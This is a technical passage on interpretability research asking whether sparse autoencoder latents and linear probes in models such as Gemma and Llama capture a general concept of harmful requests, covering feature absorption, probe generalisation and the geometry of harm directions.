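An overlap of 0.40 means that two ordinary TopK SAEs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical token. Allowing negative activations raises this to about 31. The SAE with the most accurate reconstructions was the least stable, although the same design was almost perfectly stable on the simpler of two synthetic datasets. Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee stability either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the most useful latents may not recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

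If a gap appears with one seed but not another, it can't come from the model alone. Even a gap that appears with every seed could still come from the SAE, because in the earlier toy model absorption is the best solution to the training problem, so every run should find it.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that SAEs are nearly identifiable under certain conditions, but these conditions exclude the dictionary a person would want for nested concepts. One condition is that, for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. If fraud always implies harm and both have clean latents, any two fraud requests share both latents, so the fraud latent fails this condition. The absorbed dictionary can meet it because its harm and fraud latents never fire together.

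### What a clean harm latent would prove

Suppose a Matryoshka SAE has a latent that fires on all ten kinds of harmful request, including the fake invoice. This would be good evidence that an ordinary SAE is at fault when its harm latent doesn't fire on fraud. It would be weaker evidence that the model has a general concept of harm worth editing, because the nested loss rewards general latents.

The ten-category example shows how strong this preference can be. Suppose the first group has room for only one latent for harmful requests, and a fraction $a$ of each category's squared length is shared. As in the hedging calculation, the best direction is the one that captures the most squared length on average. With $a = 0.1$, a general latent along the pooled direction captures 19%, while a latent along a single category captures 10.9%, so the general latent is the better choice. It fires at the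 same strength on every kind of harm, although nine tenths of each category's representation is specific to that category. Because of hedging, only about 53% of the general latent's squared length lies along the shared component, and the rest lies along an average of the ten specific parts.

If the categories share nothing, the general latent has no advantage. It captures 10%, the same as a latent for any one of ten equally common categories, and less than a latent for the most common category if their frequencies differ. A clean harm latent in a Matryoshka SAE therefore suggests that the categories share something, though not necessarily much. It also doesn't show that the shared part is harm, since alarming vocabulary could produce the same latent.

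Agreement between SAE designs would help if the designs don't share the same preference. Finding the harm latent in both a Matryoshka SAE and a Tree SAE adds little, because both use a nested loss. An ordinary wide SAE is a better comparison. If the categories share a tenth of their squared length, the decoder directions of its latents for fraud, poison and violence should have cosines of about 0.1 with one another, almost five times the typical cosine between random directions in Gemma 2 2B. As a control, a researcher could look for a latent that covers an arbitrary set of unrelated topics. If the Matryoshka SAE has latents like that too, its harm latent is weaker evidence that the model has a harm concept.

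The latent also needs a causal test, because a latent can easily get a sensible label. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review experiments on SAEs whose decoder or encoder stayed at its random starting values, or whose decoder directions could move only slightly, while the rest trained normally. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability and 0.69 on detecting concepts with one latent, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They matched fully trained SAEs on one test of editing facts. They did much worse than fully trained SAEs when tested on whether their latents could control how a model chooses which name completes a sentence, a behaviour whose mechanism researchers had already worked out.

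For harm, the latent's direction should change how the model treats the fake invoice, and the effect should match that of a general harm direction found by another method. Similarity between the two directions isn't enough. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment with 22 features whose directions an SAE had recovered almost exactly. Even so, 2 of the 22 features never activated their matching latent in a well-trained SAE, and up to 17 never did in a degraded one.

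If no design produced a general harm latent, that would make a missing concept more likely but wouldn't prove it. The training data may have contained too few harmful requests for the SAEs to learn a latent for them, or all the designs may handle such a concept badly. Researchers could instead use labelled requests to look for a shared direction in the activations themselves.

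## Probes and sparse latents compared on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues tested dense probes and SAE latents on the same harmful requests to see whether the latents could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. They expected the SAEs to do well. A dense probe can draw on thousands of coordinates, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents seemed less likely to do this, and so more likely to work on unfamiliar requests.

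### The DeepMind experiment

The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its residual stream at layer 20. Their harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a public test set, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Including altered copies of these requests, they had 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 for validation. To test whether a probe generalized beyond its training data, they used another 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other sources, including a benchmark of harmless requests that chat models tend to refuse by mistake.

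The altered copies included the disguised harmful requests and the harmless word-counting tasks described earlier. The out-of-distribution set used different disguises and harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms, so a probe couldn't succeed there just by memorising the ones in its training data.

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. Single latents did much worse. A probe on about 20 latents could fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on the validation examples, but transferred less well than the dense probe. The researchers had predicted that it would transfer better.

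The SAEs did worse than the dense probe partly because their training data was ordinary web text formatted as user prompts, with no real conversations. Fine-tuning them on chats closed about half the gap, and the best single latent then came close to the dense probe in some out-of-distribution tests. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats helped about as much. Further variations, such as adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, made no clear difference. This counts against the idea that SAEs lack a general harm latent only because they see too few harmful requests, though the measurements were noisy. Partly because of this study, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

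### Absorbed information and lost information

Absorption could explain why a probe needs many latents to detect harm, but not why a probe does worse when it can use everything the SAE reconstructs.

Let $w$ be the dense probe's direction. The SAE splits the probe's score on an activation $x$ into three parts:

$$w \cdot x \;=\; \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot b_{dec} \;+\; w \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

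The sum is the latents' contribution to the score, the middle term is a constant, and the last term is the reconstruction error's contribution. Absorption moves the harm component from one latent's term to another's. On the fake invoice, the fraud latent contributes what the harm latent would have, and the total stays the same. If the SAE fails to reconstruct some of the harm component, that part is included in the last term.

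Smith and colleagues tested for this loss by training linear probes on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of on $x$. On held-out examples from the training distribution, these probes lost only about 0.002 AUROC. On the out-of-distribution examples, they lost 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. The loss of 0.048 means that the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions ranked about one pair of requests in twenty wrongly, compared with roughly one in a thousand for the dense probe.

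In the ten-category example, a probe on SAE reconstructions can do well on familiar kinds of requests and fail on new ones. Suppose all ten kinds of harm share the component $p$, but the SAE reconstructs only the specific part $c_i$. A probe trained on reconstructions from all ten categories still works because it can put some weight on each $c_i$. If we leave fraud out of the training data, that probe fails on fraud, while a probe on the residual stream succeeds because it can use $p$.

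Suppose the SAE has absorbed $p$ into the ten category latents. The reconstruction still contains $p$, so a probe trained on the reconstruction detects fraud. A sparse probe on the nine latents that were useful in training misses fraud because it gives the fraud latent no weight.

| Trained on nine categories, tested on fraud | Probe on the residual stream | Probe on the reconstruction | Probe on the nine latents |
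|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component, absorbed | Detects it | Detects it | Chance |
| Shared component, lost | Detects it | Chance | Chance |
| Separate categories | Chance | Chance | Chance |

The DeepMind results look like a mixture of the first two rows. The dense probe transferred almost perfectly, the probe on the reconstruction lost a little, and the sparse probe also fell short. The results don't look like the bottom row, but this is weaker evidence for a shared harm component than it seems. The unfamiliar requests came from new sources and in new disguises, but they may not have involved new kinds of harm. If the training requests and the unfamiliar ones both included fraud, violence and poison, a dense probe could have transferred even if the model had a separate direction for each.

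The loss of 0.048 also doesn't prove that the information is gone. The probe may have learned to rely on the wrong parts of the reconstruction. If so, training it on reconstructions of the unfamiliar requests would bring the score back up. If the score stayed down, the SAE would have discarded information that a linear probe needs.

### Results on 113 other tasks

Sparse probes also fall short on tasks other than detecting harm. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page. Most of their experiments used the base version of Gemma 2 9B, also at layer 20. They gave SAE probes 16 or 128 latents and compared them with five methods that used the raw activations. Because an SAE discards some information, they didn't expect SAE probes to win when there was plenty of clean data,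 so they also tested four harder conditions: very few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test examples that differed from the training ones.

SAE probes gave no average advantage in any of them. To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, the researchers picked whichever did best on validation data, first without SAE probes as an option and then with them. With ample data, adding SAE probes led to one being picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

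Overall, SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of the datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, the figure rose to 19.6% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just its value on the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the dense probes could also combine information from the whole text.

One exception is Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes probes for detecting personal information in messages to a company's AI agent. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and then used them on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE latents handled this change much better than probes on raw activations. Goodfire suggests that one reason is that its SAE had only eight latents per coordinate, compared with 32 in most earlier studies, so its concepts may have split less.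 The task also differed, since the probes labelled individual tokens rather than whole requests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that such results need not contradict the negative ones, since the studies differ in how they combine tokens, choose latents and set up the alternative methods.

A probe that uses few inputs can still outperform a dense one. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a model needs a tool to complete a task. With 900 training prompts, a sparse probe on 151 of the model's own neurons had an AUROC of 0.934, against 0.880 for a dense probe. The dense probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but generalised less well, as Smith and colleagues had expected dense probes to do when detecting harm.

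### Four readings of the gap

Smith and colleagues suggested four reasons why the sparse probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or may lack some of their directions. It may also represent accidental differences between the datasets just as well as it represents real signs of harm, in which case making a probe sparse would not make it more likely to use the real signs. They guessed that several of these reasons applied at once.

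The evidence best supports the explanation that the SAE learned concepts badly. Fine-tuning changed only the SAE, so the half of the gap that it closed can't have come from a concept missing from the model. It is less clear that the fault was absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, including the Matryoshka SAE, which greatly reduces absorption of first-letter features. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. If absorption were the main reason that sparse probes fail, we might expect a clearer improvement. However, these probes used 16 latents, so they could have made up for some absorption by including the narrower latents.

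Missing directions probably explain a smaller part. Fine-tuning reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039, so most of its benefit seems to have come from latents that divided the information better.

The evidence about accidental differences is mixed. Smith and colleagues found that a latent responding to question marks was among the best for their task because only the harmless requests contained questions. They corrected the data, which helped the dense probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks where SAE probes transferred badly. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost. On the third task, recognising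 politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

One of these tasks shows a different problem, which is that a latent can represent something real but narrower than its name. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A latent named "harmful request" could fail on unfamiliar requests in the same way.

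Which latents fire can also depend on how a request is presented. Mei and Ma picked the latents that shifted most consistently when the context or wording changed. Those latents moved in the same direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for randomly chosen latents. A probe that relies on a few latents may therefore depend on the kind of wrapper it saw in training, and the DeepMind test changed the wrappers.

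Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts. This is the possibility that matters most for editing values, and it is the hardest to test. The probe with 20 latents fitted the training data, but that is weak evidence about what those latents represent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with randomly initialised and frozen parts came within 3 to 8% of fully trained ones when probes used five latents. Chanin found that a random projection with a similar L0 scored about 0.745 on two sparse-probing benchmarks, where guessing would give about 0.5.

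Smith and colleagues considered that "harmful" might be a vague label that depends on who assigns it, but noted that the dense probe's success on new datasets would then be surprising. That success doesn't prove that the model has a unified concept of harmful intent, because a probe can add up separate concepts. The single latent that came close to the dense probe after fine-tuning is better evidence of a unified concept, because it would be surprising for one latent to capture most of a mixture of many unrelated concepts.

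### The supervised probe's advantage

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, he argued, sparse probes might not generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents' names and decide which ones the probe may use, much as the language model did in the living-room test.

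Another reader in the same discussion argued that the supervised probe has a built-in advantage, because it is trained to find the direction that best matches the labels, while an SAE learns without them and can't add information that wasn't in the activations. The reader also said that a probe on latents can compute only some of the functions available to a dense probe. That isn't quite right, because each latent has a threshold, which lets a probe on latents respond to combinations that no single direction can detect. But the supervised probe still has an advantage. The SAE might have found a concept that the model uses and that is close, but not identical, to the benchmark's definition of harm. Training could fit the dense probe to that definition, while the latent would lose points wherever its concept differed.

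A latent can be more accurate than the labels used to test it. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fired on ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the single latent did better than a dense probe trained on the original labels. People disagree about harm at least as much as about grammar, so some of a harm latent's apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

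The built-in advantage does not fully explain the DeepMind result. Smith and colleagues expected the dense probe to win on its training distribution, but the gap on unfamiliar requests surprised them. The advantage would carry over to those requests only to the extent that the new datasets defined harm the same way as the old ones. One of the study's authors told Marks that he would have accepted slightly worse SAE probes, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concept.

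A better test would use the latents to predict the model's behavior. The reader who raised the built-in advantage proposed predicting whether the model will refuse a request. If a latent predicted refusals better than the dense harm probe did, that would suggest that the model used what the latent represented and that the label "harm" didn't quite fit.

*Position* (2025) argues that SAEs may still be the better tool for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label. Harm is a concept people already label, so a dense probe is the obvious choice for detecting it. Google has since added probes to production versions of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

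### When dense probes fail too

Later studies suggest that the dense probe's near-perfect transfer was not typical. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on it. On Llama 3.1 8B, a dense probe had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing. When the test dataset was left out of training, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.912, and a classifier on SAE latents scored lower, at 0.838. The two classifiers used different layers, but that probably doesn't explain the gap between them, since the dense probe was about equally accurate at the SAE's layer.

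Fomin also gives the best support for the idea that accidental differences compete with real signs of harm. When one dataset was left out of the training data, some latents lost much of their weight in the classifier, or even switched from counting as evidence of malice to counting against it. Between 28% and 44% of the most important latents depended on particular datasets in this way. The latents also predicted which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 89% for raw activations. Several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly.

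*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a more severe failure. Its dense probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these new requests as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100% when the researchers also rephrased the harmless versions, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased.

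The training data for these probes contained no harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, so training did not penalize them for relying on phrasing. The DeepMind training set included harmless prompts that contained harmful text, which may be why the dense probe trained on it did much better. Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. A probe can rank new requests correctly and still misclassify most of them if all the scores shift, so their results on new datasets, some close to zero, exaggerate how much worse the probes became at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

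A probe's ranking of harmful requests above harmless ones can also get worse on new data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained dense probes on 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. On kinds of prompt that the probes hadn't seen, they had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four base models. The best classifier that used only the text reached 0.728, so the activations contained something beyond alarming words. On a different benchmark, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

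That benchmark, OR-Bench, resembles the one that supplied some of the unfamiliar harmless requests in the DeepMind study. The DeepMind probe had about nine times as many training examples, including deliberately misleading ones, and used a chat model. Using a chat model doesn't seem to be enough, because Tsatsos found that the same probes gained at most 0.053 when applied to the chat versions. Wrong labels may also be part of the problem, because OR-Bench takes its labels from a moderation procedure that can be wrong.

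Some simple probes do transfer well between datasets. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted directions on just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of 12 small models. The average AUROC was 0.982 on a test set that included three collections of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, the probes caught only about 80% of the harmful ones.

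The direction also depended on where the probe read the activations. In four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction on each coordinate's highest value across the request, and another on the last token before the model's reply. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer, yet each detected harm well on the other's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. An editor therefore can't tell from detection alone which of them, if either, is the model's general harm direction.

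## How general harm and its categories are arranged in activation space

The angles and lengths of the category vectors can show whether different kinds of harm share a direction, which a probe's accuracy can't. In the shared case of the ten-category example, category $i$ had the activation $p + c_i$, the cosine between two categories was 0.5, and the pooled direction accounted for 55% of each category's squared length. In the separate case, category $i$ had the activation $d_i$, the cosine was 0, and the pooled direction accounted for 10%.

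### A child's vector that contains its parent's

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for expecting the form $p + c_i$. It studies concepts such as "animal" and "mammal" at the end of a model, where the model turns its last vector into probabilities for the next token. One concept is subordinate to another if every token that has the first also has the second, as every mammal word is also an animal word. Adding a concept's vector should make that concept more likely without changing the relative probabilities of the concepts below it. For example, adding the "animal" vector should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds.

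It follows that every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, so "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". Park, Choe and colleagues also prove that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0 .$$

The "mammal" vector is therefore the "animal" vector plus a vector at right angles to it, which is the shared case again. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 and found angles close to the predicted right angles.

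If harm followed this pattern, the vector for fraud would contain the whole vector for general harm. But the theory covers only the final layer and the words a model is about to produce, while harm is a property of a whole request the model has read. The theorem also assumes that the parent concept has a vector, and whether general harm has one is in dispute.

The right angles are weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reran the original code on nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same right angles. They also appeared when random numbers replaced the model's trained word vectors. Joy and sadness were also at right angles, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The method rescales the space before measuring angles, which pushes word vectors towards right angles whatever the words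 mean.

The separate case has the same property. Its pooled direction is the average $\bar{d}$ of ten unrelated vectors, and

$$\bar{d} \cdot (d_i - \bar{d}) = 0.1 - 0.1 = 0 .$$

Each category is thus its supposed parent plus a part at right angles to it, even though the ten categories have nothing in common. The parent's share of each category's squared length distinguishes this case from one in which the categories do share a parent.

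### Fifty-five probes that nearly coincide

Shah, Angeline and colleagues came close to measuring that share in *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025). They used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions in 11 categories and 55 subcategories, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish ten of its questions from ten everyday instructions from Alpaca. They mostly used attention-layer outputs rather than the residual stream because probes trained on those outputs worked slightly better. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data.

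They then asked how many dimensions the 55 weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_{55}$ occupy. A singular value decomposition finds the direction that contains the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. With $\sigma_k$ as the singular values, the effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge 0.95 .$$

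In every layer except the second-to-last, the effective rank was 1, so a single direction contained at least 95% of the squared length.

If all the vectors have the same length and the cosine between any two is $a$, the top direction's share is $a + (1-a)/55$. This is 1.8% if the subcategories have nothing in common and 51% if $a = 0.5$. A share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95, so the 55 probes are nearly identical. They overlap far more than the vectors in the shared case of our example.

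It is probably too much overlap to be harm alone. CatQA's subcategories include tax planning, retirement planning and lobbying, which few people would call harmful, and their probes point in nearly the same direction as the one for weapons. All the probes also contrast CatQA questions with Alpaca instructions. As the example of recipes and homework showed, subtracting a harmless average $b$ at right angles to the categories gives even separate ones a shared component. The differences $d_i - b$ have a cosine of

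$$\frac{\lVert b \rVert^2}{1 + \lVert b \rVert^2},$$

which reaches 0.95 when $b$ is about 4.4 times as long as each $d_i$. A large enough difference in style between the two collections could therefore produce the result without any shared concept of harm.

Several of Shah and colleagues' other findings fit this explanation. When they ran the probes on text from another dataset, the weapons probe in one layer and the data theft probe in another gave some of their highest scores to "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman". When they clustered the probes' weight vectors, the clusters matched CatQA's 11 categories no better than chance. When they combined all 55 probes into one detector and tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench and school maths problems, its average accuracy fell to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. A badly placed threshold may explain part of that fall, but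 a direction for harm in general should have transferred better.

When Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the average AUROC only fell from about 0.97 to 0.96. (The erasure theorem doesn't rule this out, because they deleted the probe's weight vector and not the difference in means.) The new probes were also largely aligned with one another, since one direction contained at least 84% of their squared length in every layer. So at least two shared directions distinguish CatQA from Alpaca.

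Without any intervention, the model gave safe responses to 89 of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the dominant direction from its activations raised this to 91, and so did deleting all 55 directions. Subtracting a large multiple of the dominant direction made all 100 responses safe at the best setting, with a small loss of accuracy on general knowledge questions. Steering the model this way also reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 94% to 50%, but in Qwen2 7B the same jailbreak succeeded every time with or without steering.

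A large push along a direction can change a model's behaviour even if the model barely uses that direction. Deleting the direction is a better test of whether the model uses it, and this changed two responses in a hundred. If the model used this direction to recognise harmful requests, we might also expect subtracting it to make the model comply more often, but it complied less often.

### What remains of a category without general harm

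Subtracting a closely matched harmless request removes much of the difference in style. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and sentence form. In one pair, the harmful request is about running a fake invoice scheme against a company's accounts payable, and the harmless one is about setting up a clean invoice process for accounts payable. They collected 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 drawn roughly evenly from all the categories. They used chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

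At each layer, they took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. This gave a vector $v_c$ for each category and a general harm direction $v_g$ from the mixed set. A category residual is what remains of $v_c$ after removing its overlap with $v_g$:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\lVert v_g \rVert} .$$

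As with the deletion test in the ten-category example, the angles between the residuals can't distinguish the shared and separate cases, but the residuals' effects on the model might. In the separate case, the residual has 90% of the category's squared length and contains nearly everything the model represents about that kind of harm, so adding it to a harmless request should make the request look harmful. In the shared case, the general direction represents the harm, and the residual may contain only what is specific to the topic.

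Park, Jeong and colleagues added each residual to the activations of everyday instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. They counted how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". The residual for hate, harassment and violence and the residual for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud, economic harm and malware, had weak effects or almost none.

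The order of the categories was nearly the same in every model, with rank correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen, so the differences between categories are unlikely to be noise. They could still come from the prompts, since every model was given the same kinds of pairs. Hate and pornography have distinctive vocabularies that matching can't remove. For example, one pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic one, so the residual may partly represent sexual language.

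Neither the shared nor the separate case fits all 11 categories. Hate and adult content have specific parts that the model treats as harmful even without the general direction. For fraud, the specific part seems mostly about the topic, so any harm the model represents in the fake invoice probably lies along the general direction. If so, a harm latent that doesn't fire on the invoice would be missing something the model represents.

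That inference has some weak points. The researchers scaled all the residuals to the same length before adding them, and they report the residuals' effects but not their share of each category's squared length. The weak effect for fraud could also mean that the push was too small. Gemma and Llama needed a push of 0.25 times the length of $v_g$, while Qwen barely responded at that strength and needed 0.6. $v_g$ also combines harm with whatever leads the model to refuse, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal can occur separately. In Qwen, adding the hate residual raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but led the model to refuse only 1% of the instructions.

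### From specific signals to a general one

Another experiment suggests how both cases could be true of the same model. Park, Jeong and colleagues added a category residual to a harmless request's activations at one layer, then measured how closely the activations at each later layer aligned with that layer's general harm direction. Most residuals increased this alignment more than random directions did, although both were at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer where they were added. The effect was usually largest when the researchers added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the amount they added.

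A simple mechanism would produce this result. Suppose an early layer has ten separate directions for harm, and a later layer checks for each one and writes the amount it finds into a common direction $q$:

$$x \;\to\; x + q \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{ReLU}(d_i \cdot x) .$$

This layer changes the activation for a fraud request from $d_1$ to $d_1 + q$, and for a poison request from $d_2$ to $d_2 + q$. The two categories, which were separate before the layer, now share the component $q$.

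If we add the fraud residual $d_1 - \bar{d}$ to a harmless request with an activation of zero, the result has a dot product of 0.9 with $d_1$ and $-0.1$ with each of the other nine directions. The ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the layer writes $0.9\,q$, and general harm appears although the residual contained none of it. Without the ReLU, the sum would be $0.9 - 9 \times 0.1 = 0$, and the layer would write nothing.

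The threshold matters because there is a duller explanation. The general harm direction changes from layer to layer, so a residual at right angles to it in one layer might overlap with it in the next without any computation. But if the general direction is the average of the categories, all the residuals add up to zero. Any linear process, including simply carrying the residual forward, could then raise alignment for some categories only by lowering it for others. Since most categories rose, conversion by later layers is the more plausible explanation. (The argument is only approximate here, because the general direction came from its own set of prompts.)

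The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary harmful requests follow this route. The largest pushes were 60% as long as the activation, which may be far outside the normal range. A more direct test would be to remove the fraud residual from a real fraud request's activation in an early layer and check whether the general harm component weakens in later layers.

If the model does combine specific signals in this way, an SAE trained on an early layer could lack a harm latent because the model has not yet formed a general harm concept at that layer. If an SAE is trained on a layer after the signals converge and its harm latent fails to fire on some harmful inputs, a missing concept in the model is a less likely explanation.

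### Two harm directions in the same layer

The direction also depends on how researchers turn a whole request into a single vector. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction using each coordinate's highest value across tokens and another using only the last token before the reply. In four chat models, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart. At that angle, projecting one onto the other keeps about 9% of its squared length.

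It may seem odd that both detect harm so well. Suppose that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that harmful and harmless activations differ by $D$ standard deviations along the best direction. A direction at an angle $\theta$ from the best one then has

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D = 8$, a direction 73 degrees away from the best one still has an AUROC of 0.95. With $D = 4$, turning the direction by 35 degrees lowers it only from 0.998 to 0.990.

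This would explain why probes can still work after further training. Tsatsos found that training rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees, but probes from the base model remained about as accurate. Llorente-Saguer found rotations of 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat versions of three model families, and 73 degrees in Gemma 3. In Gemma 3, the base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, it caught only 17.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

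Taking the highest value of each coordinate across tokens can also make one direction look like two. Suppose a harmful request adds a vector $p$ to one token's activation, and all the other tokens stay near zero. Taking the highest values keeps the positive coordinates of $p$ and replaces the negative ones with zero. If the negative coordinates make up half of $p$'s squared length, the result is 45 degrees from $p$, although the model has only one harm direction. This new vector may not match any real token's activation, so an SAE trained on single tokens may not learn a latent for it.

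This effect probably doesn't account for the whole 73 degrees, because the two methods also use different tokens. One uses the words of the request, while the other uses a position at the end of the chat format, just before the model answers, where researchers usually look for a refusal direction. A model could represent what the user wants in the request tokens and what it is going to do at the later position.

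Llorente-Saguer also deleted directions and fitted new ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the four chat models.

| Deleted direction | Activations used for the new direction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values | Highest values | 0.987 | 0.598 |
| Last token | Last token | 0.993 | 0.780 |
| Last token | Highest values, with chat format | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Last token | Highest values, without chat format | 0.981 | 0.979 |

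Llorente-Saguer takes the falls in the first two rows as evidence that each method's harm signal is concentrated along one direction. They are weak evidence of that, because the deleted direction was the difference in means. As the erasure theorem implies, deleting it defeats ordinary linear probes even if there are ten separate harm directions. The fitting method here was different, since it maximised a smooth version of AUROC:

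$$\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\, w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-) .$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful example, $x_j$ is a harmless one, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two class averages. The approximation holds when the differences in score are small. Deleting the difference in means makes the last term zero for every $w$, so the method has little left to improve. The method also normally starts from the difference in means, which is almost zero after the deletion. The results after deletion may not be stable, since two appendices report AUROCs of 0.813 and 0.601 for what appears to be the same last-token test on Llama 3.2 1B.

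The last two rows are more informative because no theorem guarantees their results. Deleting the last-token direction left the other method's accuracy almost unchanged, and that method's difference in means kept 89 to 98% of its length with the chat format and 99% without it. Removing one of these directions would leave the other in place.

The phrase "the harm direction" is therefore misleading without a layer, a token position and a set of harmless examples. The choice of token can matter a great deal. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction's last token explained 97 to 99% of the variance in harm projections in 71 of 75 pretraining runs of small models. Park, Jeong and colleagues measured harm at that token, but some of their pairs avoid this problem because both requests end with the same words,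 as the two invoice requests do.

### Leaving out a whole kind of harm

No published study appears to have fitted a dense harm direction on all categories but one and tested it on the one left out, using closely matched harmless requests. A study could do this with the pairs collected by Park, Jeong and colleagues, by fitting $v_g$ on ten categories and testing it on the eleventh.

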